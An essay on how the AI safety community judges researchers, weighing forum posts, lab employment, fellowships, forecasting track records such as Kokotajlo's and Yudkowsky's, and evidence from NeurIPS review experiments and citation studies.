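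*Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) is among the top-voted posts that the Alignment Forum lists. Andy Jones wrote it as an independent researcher, just after OpenAI released GPT-3. He argued that GPT-3 had cost so little, by the standards of large technology companies, that they could already afford to train something a hundred or more times bigger. He called this gap between what companies could build and what they had built an "overhang". Jones later joined Anthropic. The post can't be given sole credit for that, because in 2021 he also published a careful paper on how the performance of game-playing systems grows with computing power, but many people in the field already knew who he was by then.

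Neel Nanda turned a post into an academic credential. In August 2022 he posted an analysis of "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. Nanda had trained a network to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, and had worked out that it did so using trigonometry. He and several co-authors developed the post into a paper, which ICLR accepted as a spotlight for 2023. Nanda went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, though the post added to a reputation he had already begun to build while working at Anthropic.

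These two cases are successes, and nobody keeps a list of the good posts that went unnoticed. A post about the future of AI can also get more votes than a technical one because more readers feel able to judge it. A post that proves a useful theorem may get only twelve votes because only twelve readers understood it.

Programmes encourage applicants to write posts. The MATS fellowship, for example, advises them to publish blog posts and share research findings to build a track record and "cultivate strong references". A post can lead to a reference even if it never becomes popular, because someone who argues well with a senior researcher in the comments for a few months may gain that researcher as a referee.

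LessWrong also awards something like a delayed prize through an annual review, held since 2019, of posts from the previous calendar year, which are one to two years old when the review starts. Users nominate and review posts, and authors can add what they would now change. In the final vote, each voter has a fixed number of points, and each increase in a vote's strength uses more points than the last, which discourages people from putting all their points on one favourite. LessWrong adds the highest-ranked posts to a permanent collection and has printed the winners from the first few years as books.

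LessWrong's annual review resembles ICML's test-of-time award but judges posts much sooner, after about a year. That is long enough for the initial excitement to fade and for some predictions to fail, but too short to see whether a line of research led anywhere. The voters are also largely the same established users whose votes made the posts popular, and they have to compare posts as different as a mathematical result and an essay about friendship. Winning therefore shows that a post has kept its appeal to this audience. Most posts don't, so winning has some value.

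### A place on a laboratory's team

Daniel's employer now probably impresses people more than his post does. Frontier laboratories have far more applicants than places. They test applicants, typically with coding exercises and long conversations about research, and then ask the applicants' former colleagues about them. Outsiders can't see the test results, but they can see who got the job, which reflects a judgement by people with better evidence.

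A job at an AI laboratory adds to a safety researcher's standing because it can bring access to the newest models. Krueger told Transformer that some people feel work done without this access is less relevant. A researcher at a laboratory may see a model months before the public does, and may be able to examine its internal workings, which most outside researchers cannot do with a commercial system. Outsiders find it hard to contradict what such a person says about the newest models. But the company's name on a CV doesn't show how much access the employee had.

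Laboratories also leave some of their research unpublished. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, recalled being fairly well insulated from the commercial side of the company. Transformer reported that from around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than its rigour. Researchers adapted by avoiding projects they did not expect to be able to publish.

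This leaves outsiders with a sample of the research that is biased as well as small. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about the downsides. If a team finds ten reassuring results and ten worrying ones, and the company lets it publish eight of the reassuring ones and three of the worrying ones, someone who reads all the team's papers will think its results were mostly reassuring. They may also think that a researcher who spent two years on the worrying results did very little. That researcher's colleagues know better, which is one reason their recommendations are so valuable.

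The evidence for this comes from former employees who spoke anonymously about one company, and people who leave are more likely to be unhappy. Still, a company that reviews everything its staff publish has an obvious interest in the outcome, even if nobody acts on it in a particular case.

Laboratories usually pay staff partly in shares, so a safety researcher who concludes that a product should not go on sale is arguing against their own financial interest. Similar concerns apply to organisations that check the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. Transformer reports that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends or partners at a laboratory.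 Its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but the article concludes that the ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

The field probably cannot entirely avoid drawing its evaluators from AI companies. Evaluators need to understand the systems they test, and for years the best place to learn about them has been inside those companies. A rule against hiring former laboratory staff would make METR more independent and probably less competent. But outsiders can reasonably object when an evaluator's main qualification is having worked for the company under evaluation, because that company has then had some influence over who counts as an expert on it.

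Laboratories' prestige may also affect which subjects people choose, since students can see which topics the famous laboratories are hiring for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the step-by-step methods inside a network, "misguided". He blames the surge on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Hendrycks has a competing research agenda, and other people think that interpretability deserves the attention.

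### Fellowships

People with neither a famous post nor a laboratory job usually try for a fellowship. MATS, one such fellowship, says it selects about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It looks for commitment to reducing the risks from AI, relevant research or skills, and credible references, and many of its mentors also set a coding test or a sample research task. Transformer reported that applications rose about twentyfold in three years.

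A fellowship programme's admission rate mostly reflects how many people applied, though applicants and employers tend to read a low rate as a sign of quality. If 1,000 people compete for 50 places and 100 of them are strong, a programme that chose at random would end up with about 5 strong fellows, while one with excellent judgement might end up with 40. Both would have an admission rate of 5 per cent, but the records of their past fellows can show the difference.

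Finishing a fellowship is stronger evidence of a researcher's ability than getting into one, because a mentor has watched the fellow work for several months. Employers who know the mentor can ask about the fellow, while others see only a line on a CV and treat the fellowship as a credential, much like a degree. Fellows list it that way too. For example, one participant's biography on *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, a page from the research fellowship ERA, lists a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and then two earlier safety fellowships, one of them MATS.

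Christopher Clay collected profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine AI safety fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that 139 of them, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | People in the data | Had done another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |
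| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI (AI policy) | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |

The order in which people do fellowships gives a rough ranking of them, much as the flow of new professors between universities does for universities. People more often do MATS after another fellowship than before one, and the reverse is true of ERA. The ERA result surprised Clay, who considered ERA about as prestigious as most of the others. It is based on only 25 people, so it may be due to chance, which is less likely for the larger gap at MATS. Clay's data also include people who were still on a fellowship and hadn't had time to do another, so the figures for later fellowships are probably too low.

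Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme. A commenter saw nothing wrong with it, arguing that a fellowship pays for a career change, which takes some people six months instead of three. Both could be right about different people, since a second fellowship might teach someone a new subject or just let them stay in the field while waiting for a job.

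His estimate that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety is less reliable. He had no fixed definition of working in the field and judged cases quickly with the help of AI tools, and several readers found the number surprisingly high. He may also have missed alumni who left the field, if they were less likely to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 4.5 per cent of alumni, or around 30 people, had taken jobs at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams.

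Clay has also argued that research fellowships reinforce their own status. By his count, there were more than 20 full-time programmes, and only three were for people who did not want to do research. Ambitious newcomers see that the visible rewards go to researchers and compete for those. The winners are more likely to stay in the field, where they also fill other jobs, including management and advocacy, although they were selected for research. Once they are hiring, they may favour applicants with the same credential. He imagines two candidates for a senior management post, one who went from MATS into research and was later promoted, and one with a business degree and years of experience managing people at a technology company. He thinks many employers in the field would see the first as more committed to its aims, even if the second had spent a lot of free time on them.

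*AI safety undervalues founders* similarly argues that capable people who might have founded organisations become researchers instead, because research roles tend to bring higher status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers. Neither piece measures how many people changed course because of these incentives. Clay relied mainly on roughly 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, and he rated his confidence as medium or low.

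An experienced hiring manager disagreed with him and would choose the former researcher of the two candidates, because a technical person can learn to manage people on the job, while a manager without technical knowledge would struggle to decide which research matters. The manager gave commitment little weight, since almost anyone who had it could show it. But the manager accepted that MATS gives applicants an advantage, because employers in the field know what the programme is and what doing well there looks like. The manager could think of four people the team had hired with less conventional backgrounds, and guessed that it might have rejected two or three of them if whoever read their applications had not happened to understand what made them unusual.

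## How much is a reputation for being right early worth?

An applicant with no fellowship or famous employer can sometimes point to a prediction that came true, and the safety community gives that a lot of weight. Its members worry mostly about future harm, so they cannot yet settle many of their disagreements by experiment, and much of their planning depends on when very powerful AI will arrive. Many of them state their beliefs as probabilities and remember who said what. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline of how AI might overtake people within a few years, and lists "previous forecasting successes" as part of its basis, along with trend data and war games. A summary on the EA Forum introduces two of the five authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, by their forecasting records.

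Academic machine learning has no close equivalent to a reputation for being right early. The nearest things are test-of-time awards and priority, the credit for publishing a result first, and both reward people for demonstrating something. A professor who told colleagues in 2015 that language models would transform the economy, but did no work on them, would get no credit for that in a tenure review. That isn't unreasonable, because other people can use a result whether or not its author has good judgement, while a correct prediction is mainly useful as evidence about whether its author's next prediction will be right.

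### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds the errors on "yes" and "no" together, which doubles these figures.)

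On average, forecasters score best when they report the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says so has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90 per cent expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. But seven times in ten the exaggerator scores 0.01 and looks like the better forecaster, so a score means little until it is averaged over many questions.

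The same arithmetic explains why people value being right early. Suppose most experts give an event a 5 per cent chance and Daniel gives it 40. If it happens, Daniel scores 0.36 and the experts 0.90. He gave the outcome eight times the probability they did, so an observer who began by trusting both equally should now favour Daniel's view of the subject by eight to one. If the experts had also said 40 per cent, the observer would have learned nothing about who understands the subject better. If the event doesn't happen, the observer should favour the experts by only about 1.6 to one, so a bold forecast that turns out wrong does fairly little damage to Daniel's reputation.

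### Hits, misses and luck

Most of the community's celebrated predictions came without probabilities. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that networks keep gaining abilities as developers give them more data and computing power, and that the gains showed no sign of running out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that most people had scoffed at GPT-3 as an absurd waste for modest improvements. Companies have since built much larger and more capable models.

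Branwen wrote the essay after seeing GPT-3, though, and admits in it that the lack of diminishing returns surprised "most (including myself)". OpenAI's researchers had published their scaling laws months before and had already bet the company's money on them. Branwen deserves credit for seeing what the evidence meant sooner than many professionals, and for saying so in public.

LessWrong also published the opposite prediction. In 2021 the blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. Few people would defend that now. LessWrong's well-known writers were on both sides in 2021, so the forum as a whole doesn't deserve credit for Branwen's success.

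Kokotajlo's reputation began with *What 2026 looks like*, an essay he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge.

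In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him year by year. Kokotajlo had expected text predictors to become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that call on one another and check each other's work, and developers built these in roughly that order. He had also expected models to cost over $100 million to train by 2023 and to earn enough to cover it. But he wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological camps. He also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, maths and web research. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" on the exact years.

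It's hard to grade a story like this fairly. If it contains twenty details and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 12 per cent, so a few misses are forgivable. But nobody agreed in advance which details would count, and readers tend to remember the striking ones. Kokotajlo conceded that his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge. On propaganda, he first said that he had basically missed, then that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realising, and finally that he was probably wrong. The second of these positions shouldn't earn him credit, because nobody could tell whether it was true.

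Luck is a bigger problem, because many people make bold predictions and the community remembers the ones who turn out to be right. Suppose 200 people publish five-year scenarios. Five have real insight and a 40 per cent chance of looking right, while the other 195 are guessing and have a 2 per cent chance. On average, about two of the insightful people and four of the guessers will look right, so someone with one success has roughly a one in three chance of being insightful. After a second, independent success, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

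Few correct forecasts are independent of one another. Someone who simply expects AI to move faster than most people think will look right on dozens of questions whenever AI does move fast, all because of that one belief. It is therefore useful to compare a forecaster with others who held the same belief. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the compiler marked mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did, which gave him a squared error of 0.36. Kokotajlo was also bullish but came much closer on the pace, which counts in his favour more than being right about the general direction.

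### Grading your own forecasts

*AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo a second test, this time with numerical predictions. Its title misleads people because he and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving) were later. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be, and that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true.

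In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best model to score 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue, at roughly $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion.

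The authors didn't always choose the figures that favoured them. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven of those concerned computing power, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure. They also reported two comparisons for the length of coding task that AI could complete. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from their model and 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

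By August they had raised the estimate, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of real events at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. Part of the rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the SWE-bench forecast, one of their worst. Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may well be right, but forecasters rarely ask that question about predictions that came true. They did say plainly that China had not merged its AI projects as they had expected.

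Their view changed sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the boldest version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible, and the 2025 scenario has held up better than its authors' later revisions.

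The technology writer Ramez Naam, an outside critic, reads the same autumn differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He points to OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. Naam and METR are using different measures, so both could be right. Naam also grants that these forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". He can argue with them in detail because they published numbers, which few people with a reputation for foresight do.

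### Early about the danger, wrong about the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the longest and most disputed record. He was warning that AI could destroy humanity when hardly anyone in a machine learning department would discuss it. In April 2022 he argued in an essay that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and many newcomers gave his view great weight because he had been early. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022 by Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance, questioned this. Garfinkel thought it reasonable for people who know little about AI to defer to someone, but doubted that Yudkowsky's record justified giving his estimates so much extra weight.

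Garfinkel went back to Yudkowsky's early writings. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one small project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, mainly through better ideas and without enormous computers. AI has instead come from very large companies using more and more hardware, and the AI Futures Project puts the leading American company no more than about two months ahead of its rivals.

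Some of the replies were fair. Yudkowsky made the nanotechnology forecast when he was young, and a list of misses alone, like a list of hits alone, is not a track record. Cautious researchers who never make firm predictions have no misses to list. Yudkowsky has also claimed successes. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in days with a fairly simple design, supported his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson disagreed, and the two had not agreed in advance on what would settle it.

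By the end, both sides largely accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but they disagreed about how to respond to that. Garfinkel thought people should give Yudkowsky's probabilities less weight than those of careful researchers who say fewer original things but judge the odds better. The other side thought original thinkers matter most for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so readers should correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected worldview a lot of weight. In comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel later said he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

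Readers can correct for a forecaster's overconfidence only if they know how large it is. If events that someone calls 95 per cent likely happen half the time, readers can treat that person's 95 as 50. Yudkowsky has made too few dated forecasts with probabilities for anyone to work out such a correction. His record is therefore a good reason to study the questions he raised, but not to adopt his estimate of the chance of extinction.

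Being wrong about the route also matters in practice, because the right precautions depend on it. Secrecy and a finished theory are needed if a small team might succeed overnight, but if the work is done by rival companies with huge data centres, governments have something to inspect.

Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive, produced at Open Philanthropy, was also wrong in one component. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she estimated that better algorithms would add 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said she was least sure of this part. Nostalgebraist had complained at the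 time that the model depended on one or two guessed numbers. The complaint was sound, although the blogger mainly blamed a different number. A reader who had dismissed nostalgebraist after the failed prediction about language models would have missed it.

### How the credentialed experts did

Academics might reply that people on a forum who are known for their predictions will inevitably look good if nobody checks them against experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, has compared subject experts with superforecasters, who earned that title with accurate forecasts on earlier questions, often about geopolitics. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 169 people from the two groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups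 were about equally accurate.

Both groups were too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models did much better than either group expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. The Brier scores for those forecasts, where lower is better, are 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts' knowledge helped, but a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

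Later forecasts show much the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median guess was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 (0 is best and 1 is worst)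 if the proof stands.

Researchers with Marta's markers are therefore not generally better at predicting AI, and on these questions they did worse than the people the field used to dismiss. Kokotajlo told Collier that the sensible moderates "keep getting wrecked", but he accepted that a few insiders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected too much too soon.

Who looks right also depends on which questions and dates are chosen. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached only 81. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts. People who expect it later will therefore tend to look wiser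 in a year when benchmark scores are disappointing, whether or not they are right about when it will arrive.

### From forecasting to research

The superforecasters had proved themselves on other questions, but their skill carried over poorly to AI. A forecasting record is even weaker evidence of skill at technical research, because a researcher has to design experiments and notice when they go wrong, while a forecaster only has to judge what others will achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky did his own research, said in 2020 that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

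A good record is probably some evidence of which problems a researcher will choose. Someone who understood in 2020 that scaling would continue had a reason to study large language models while many others were still working on game-playing agents, and several years of work on the right systems is very valuable. But a hiring manager also needs to know whether the person can carry out the work, and will learn more about that from a coding test or a former supervisor.

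A reputation for foresight in one subject carries over to others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents a policy proposal from Kokotajlo's team, some of which he wrote himself, as the work of "the best AI forecasters alive". The proposal includes a joint regulatory system with China. Forecasting the growth of coding agents is some preparation for designing a treaty, but nobody has tested how much. A forecasting record also leaves claims about safety untested. One reader of the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that its authors could grade their predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but not whether a model was really aligned, at least until something went badly wrong.

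## Do the markers of either community predict good research?

The judgements of conference reviewers, fellowship mentors and referees are a more direct assessment of research than a forecasting record is, but they need checking too, usually by getting a second opinion on the same work or seeing how it fared later. Researchers have done both in academic machine learning. The AI safety community has much less evidence of either kind, and most of it comes from one fellowship's admissions data.

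### Two committees, the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, wanted to know how much whether a paper was accepted depended on who reviewed it. They randomly picked about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees reviewed.

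| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, about 26 per cent, which was close to the chairs' forecasts of 25 per cent (Cortes) and 20 per cent (Lawrence). But each committee rejected most of its papers, so the overall rate understates their disagreement about which papers were good enough to accept. Committee 1 rejected half of the 44 papers that Committee 2 accepted. If NeurIPS had repeated its reviewing with different people, about half the papers at the conference would have been different. The committees agreed on 74 per cent of decisions, compared with the roughly 64 per cent expected if they had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate.

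The estimate of one half comes from fewer than 50 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true figure could be anywhere from about 38 to 64 per cent. NeurIPS therefore repeated the experiment in 2021, again with a tenth of submissions, when the conference was more than five times as large. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers and that a rerun would again have changed about half of the accepted list. Growth had not made reviewing noticeably worse. They also found that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Spotlights fared no better than other accepted papers, as one committee rejected over half of those the other had recommended.

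Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the disagreement came from by treating each score as the sum of the quality all the paper's reviewers would see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal opinion. So after the chairs had corrected for harshness, about half the variation in scores came from reviewers' personal opinions.

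Averaging several reviewers' scores should remove much of the variance due to individual reviewers. With three reviewers, that variance falls to a third, or 0.42, so the two committees' average scores should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers discuss a paper with one another and may adjust their scores, which would make the scores less independent.

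More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. When most academics considered AI safety a fringe subject, two committees could easily have agreed to reject a good paper on it.

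Luck matters most for people with short CVs. Suppose Marta submits four papers during her doctorate and each has an even chance of acceptance. She has a 31 per cent chance of having three or four accepted and the same chance of having one or none accepted, and an employer would judge her very differently in the two cases. She can send rejected papers elsewhere, so luck evens out over a career, but a student applying for a first job has had little time for that. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence warn against counting papers at top conferences to measure a researcher's quality, and they note that companies had begun to count them in performance reviews.

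### What became of the papers

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the papers had been cited over the previous seven years. For the 414 accepted papers, they compared the average review score with the number of citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the result. The correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the true value could easily be zero.

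Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their own reviews. Their answers about impact correlated with citations at 0.16. Their confidence was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found that 427 of those 680 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. Among the traced papers, review scores did correlate with citations, at 0.22. But the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

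Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast is a statistical effect, because accepted papers nearly all have high scores and a relationship is harder to see within a narrow range. If scores followed a bell curve and were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation is 0.05, about two standard errors lower. Review scores therefore probably do become less informative near the top, but "no correlation" overstates the change.

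### Prizes and the h-index

Prize committees have a harder job than reviewers, because they choose among papers that reviewers already liked. Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CAUSALCITE*, tested how well prizes match a paper's later influence. A plain citation count gives a passing mention as much weight as a citation to work that the citing paper depends on, so they built a different measure. For each paper that cites the one being studied, they find up to ten papers from the same year and on the same topic that do not build on the studied paper. They then calculate how much more successful the citing paper was than these similar papers, again using logarithms of citation counts, and add up the differences across all the citing papers.

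They compared each of 74 best papers from leading AI conferences with five others from the same conference and year. The correlation between their measure and winning the prize was 0.348. For 72 test-of-time papers, each compared with ten others, it was 0.639. These correlations are not quite comparable, because winners made up a larger share of the first sample. Allowing for that, the best papers scored about 0.9 standard deviations above their comparison group and the test-of-time papers about 2.2, so the gap between the two prizes is wider than the raw correlations suggest.

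Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to best-paper committees having to forecast, while test-of-time committees only have to look back. That is surely part of the explanation, but test-of-time judges can also see citations, as ICML's did in 2026. Kumar and colleagues built their measure from citations too, so the 0.639 partly reflects both groups using the same data. The 0.348 may also overstate how well best-paper committees forecast, because a prize brings a paper readers it would not otherwise have had.

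A researcher's h-index comes from the same citations. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner used millions of papers from four fields to compare scientists' h-indices with the awards they had won, and found that the correlation had declined substantially. They linked the decline to changes in how scientists share authorship, since the index gives every co-author full credit.

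Koltun and Hafner propose dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index. Ten researchers who put all their names on ten papers with 20 citations each would then each score 2 instead of 10, while someone who wrote one of those papers alone would still score 1. The adjusted index still rewards sharing credit, but far less, and they found that it matched awards better. Awards are a marker themselves, and committees can favour famous people. The study therefore shows that the h-index has become a worse guide to the esteem of other scientists, but not necessarily to the quality of research.

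The safety community uses the h-index too. MATS advertises more than 17,000 citations and an "organizational h-index of 59" on its application page. This is a respectable collective record, though adding people can raise an organisation's h-index but never lower it, so an applicant can learn little from the figure about what a typical fellow achieves.

### What citations leave out

Cortes and Lawrence used citations because they are objective and easy to count, but acknowledged that citations miss a paper's use in industry, its effect on public policy and its value for public education. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two pieces of research had more influence. It measures influence in seven ways: citations, prizes, references in patents, attention in news and social media, GitHub stars, dataset downloads and AI model downloads.

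Some kinds of work also collect more citations for reasons unrelated to quality. Kumar and colleagues list surveys, software toolkits, datasets, heavily promoted papers and papers by established authors. The size of the subfield matters too. The test-of-time papers in their sample averaged 7,238 citations in computer vision and 1,785 in language. A hiring committee that compared a vision researcher with a language researcher by citations would mostly be comparing the two subfields.

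These counts don't measure whether a paper is correct, since authors also cite work to dispute it. They are probably least suited to safety research read mainly by a few dozen people at frontier laboratories. An internal report that persuades a company to test a model differently before release may matter a great deal and have no citations. A paper that convinces everyone to abandon a bad idea may also soon stop being cited, because nobody works on that idea any more.

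### How MATS chose its fellows

MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May, is the most detailed evidence on selection in AI safety. It evidently draws on MATS's application records, mentors' ratings of fellows and a list of alumni publications. MATS's public pages don't host or mention it, but they describe a similar admissions process and give the same numbers for summer 2026, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The document is probably genuine, but its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables, which are safer to rely on.

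About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. They described their background and motivation, and an AI model screened out those who clearly fell short. AI models then graded the remaining applications against set criteria. The largest group wanted to do experimental research, and for them research skills counted for half the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Applicants who passed chose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers.

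*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the 1,683 experimental applicants into fifths by score. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Application score | Applicants | Reached the mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Ranked, as a share of those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
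| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The commentary claims that applicants in the lowest three fifths of MATS's scores "essentially never" reached the mentors, but 260 did. These applicants are useful evidence because their scores had not already ruled them out. Mentors ranked only 22 of them, so they largely left out the low scorers too. They also passed over seven in ten applicants in the highest fifth.

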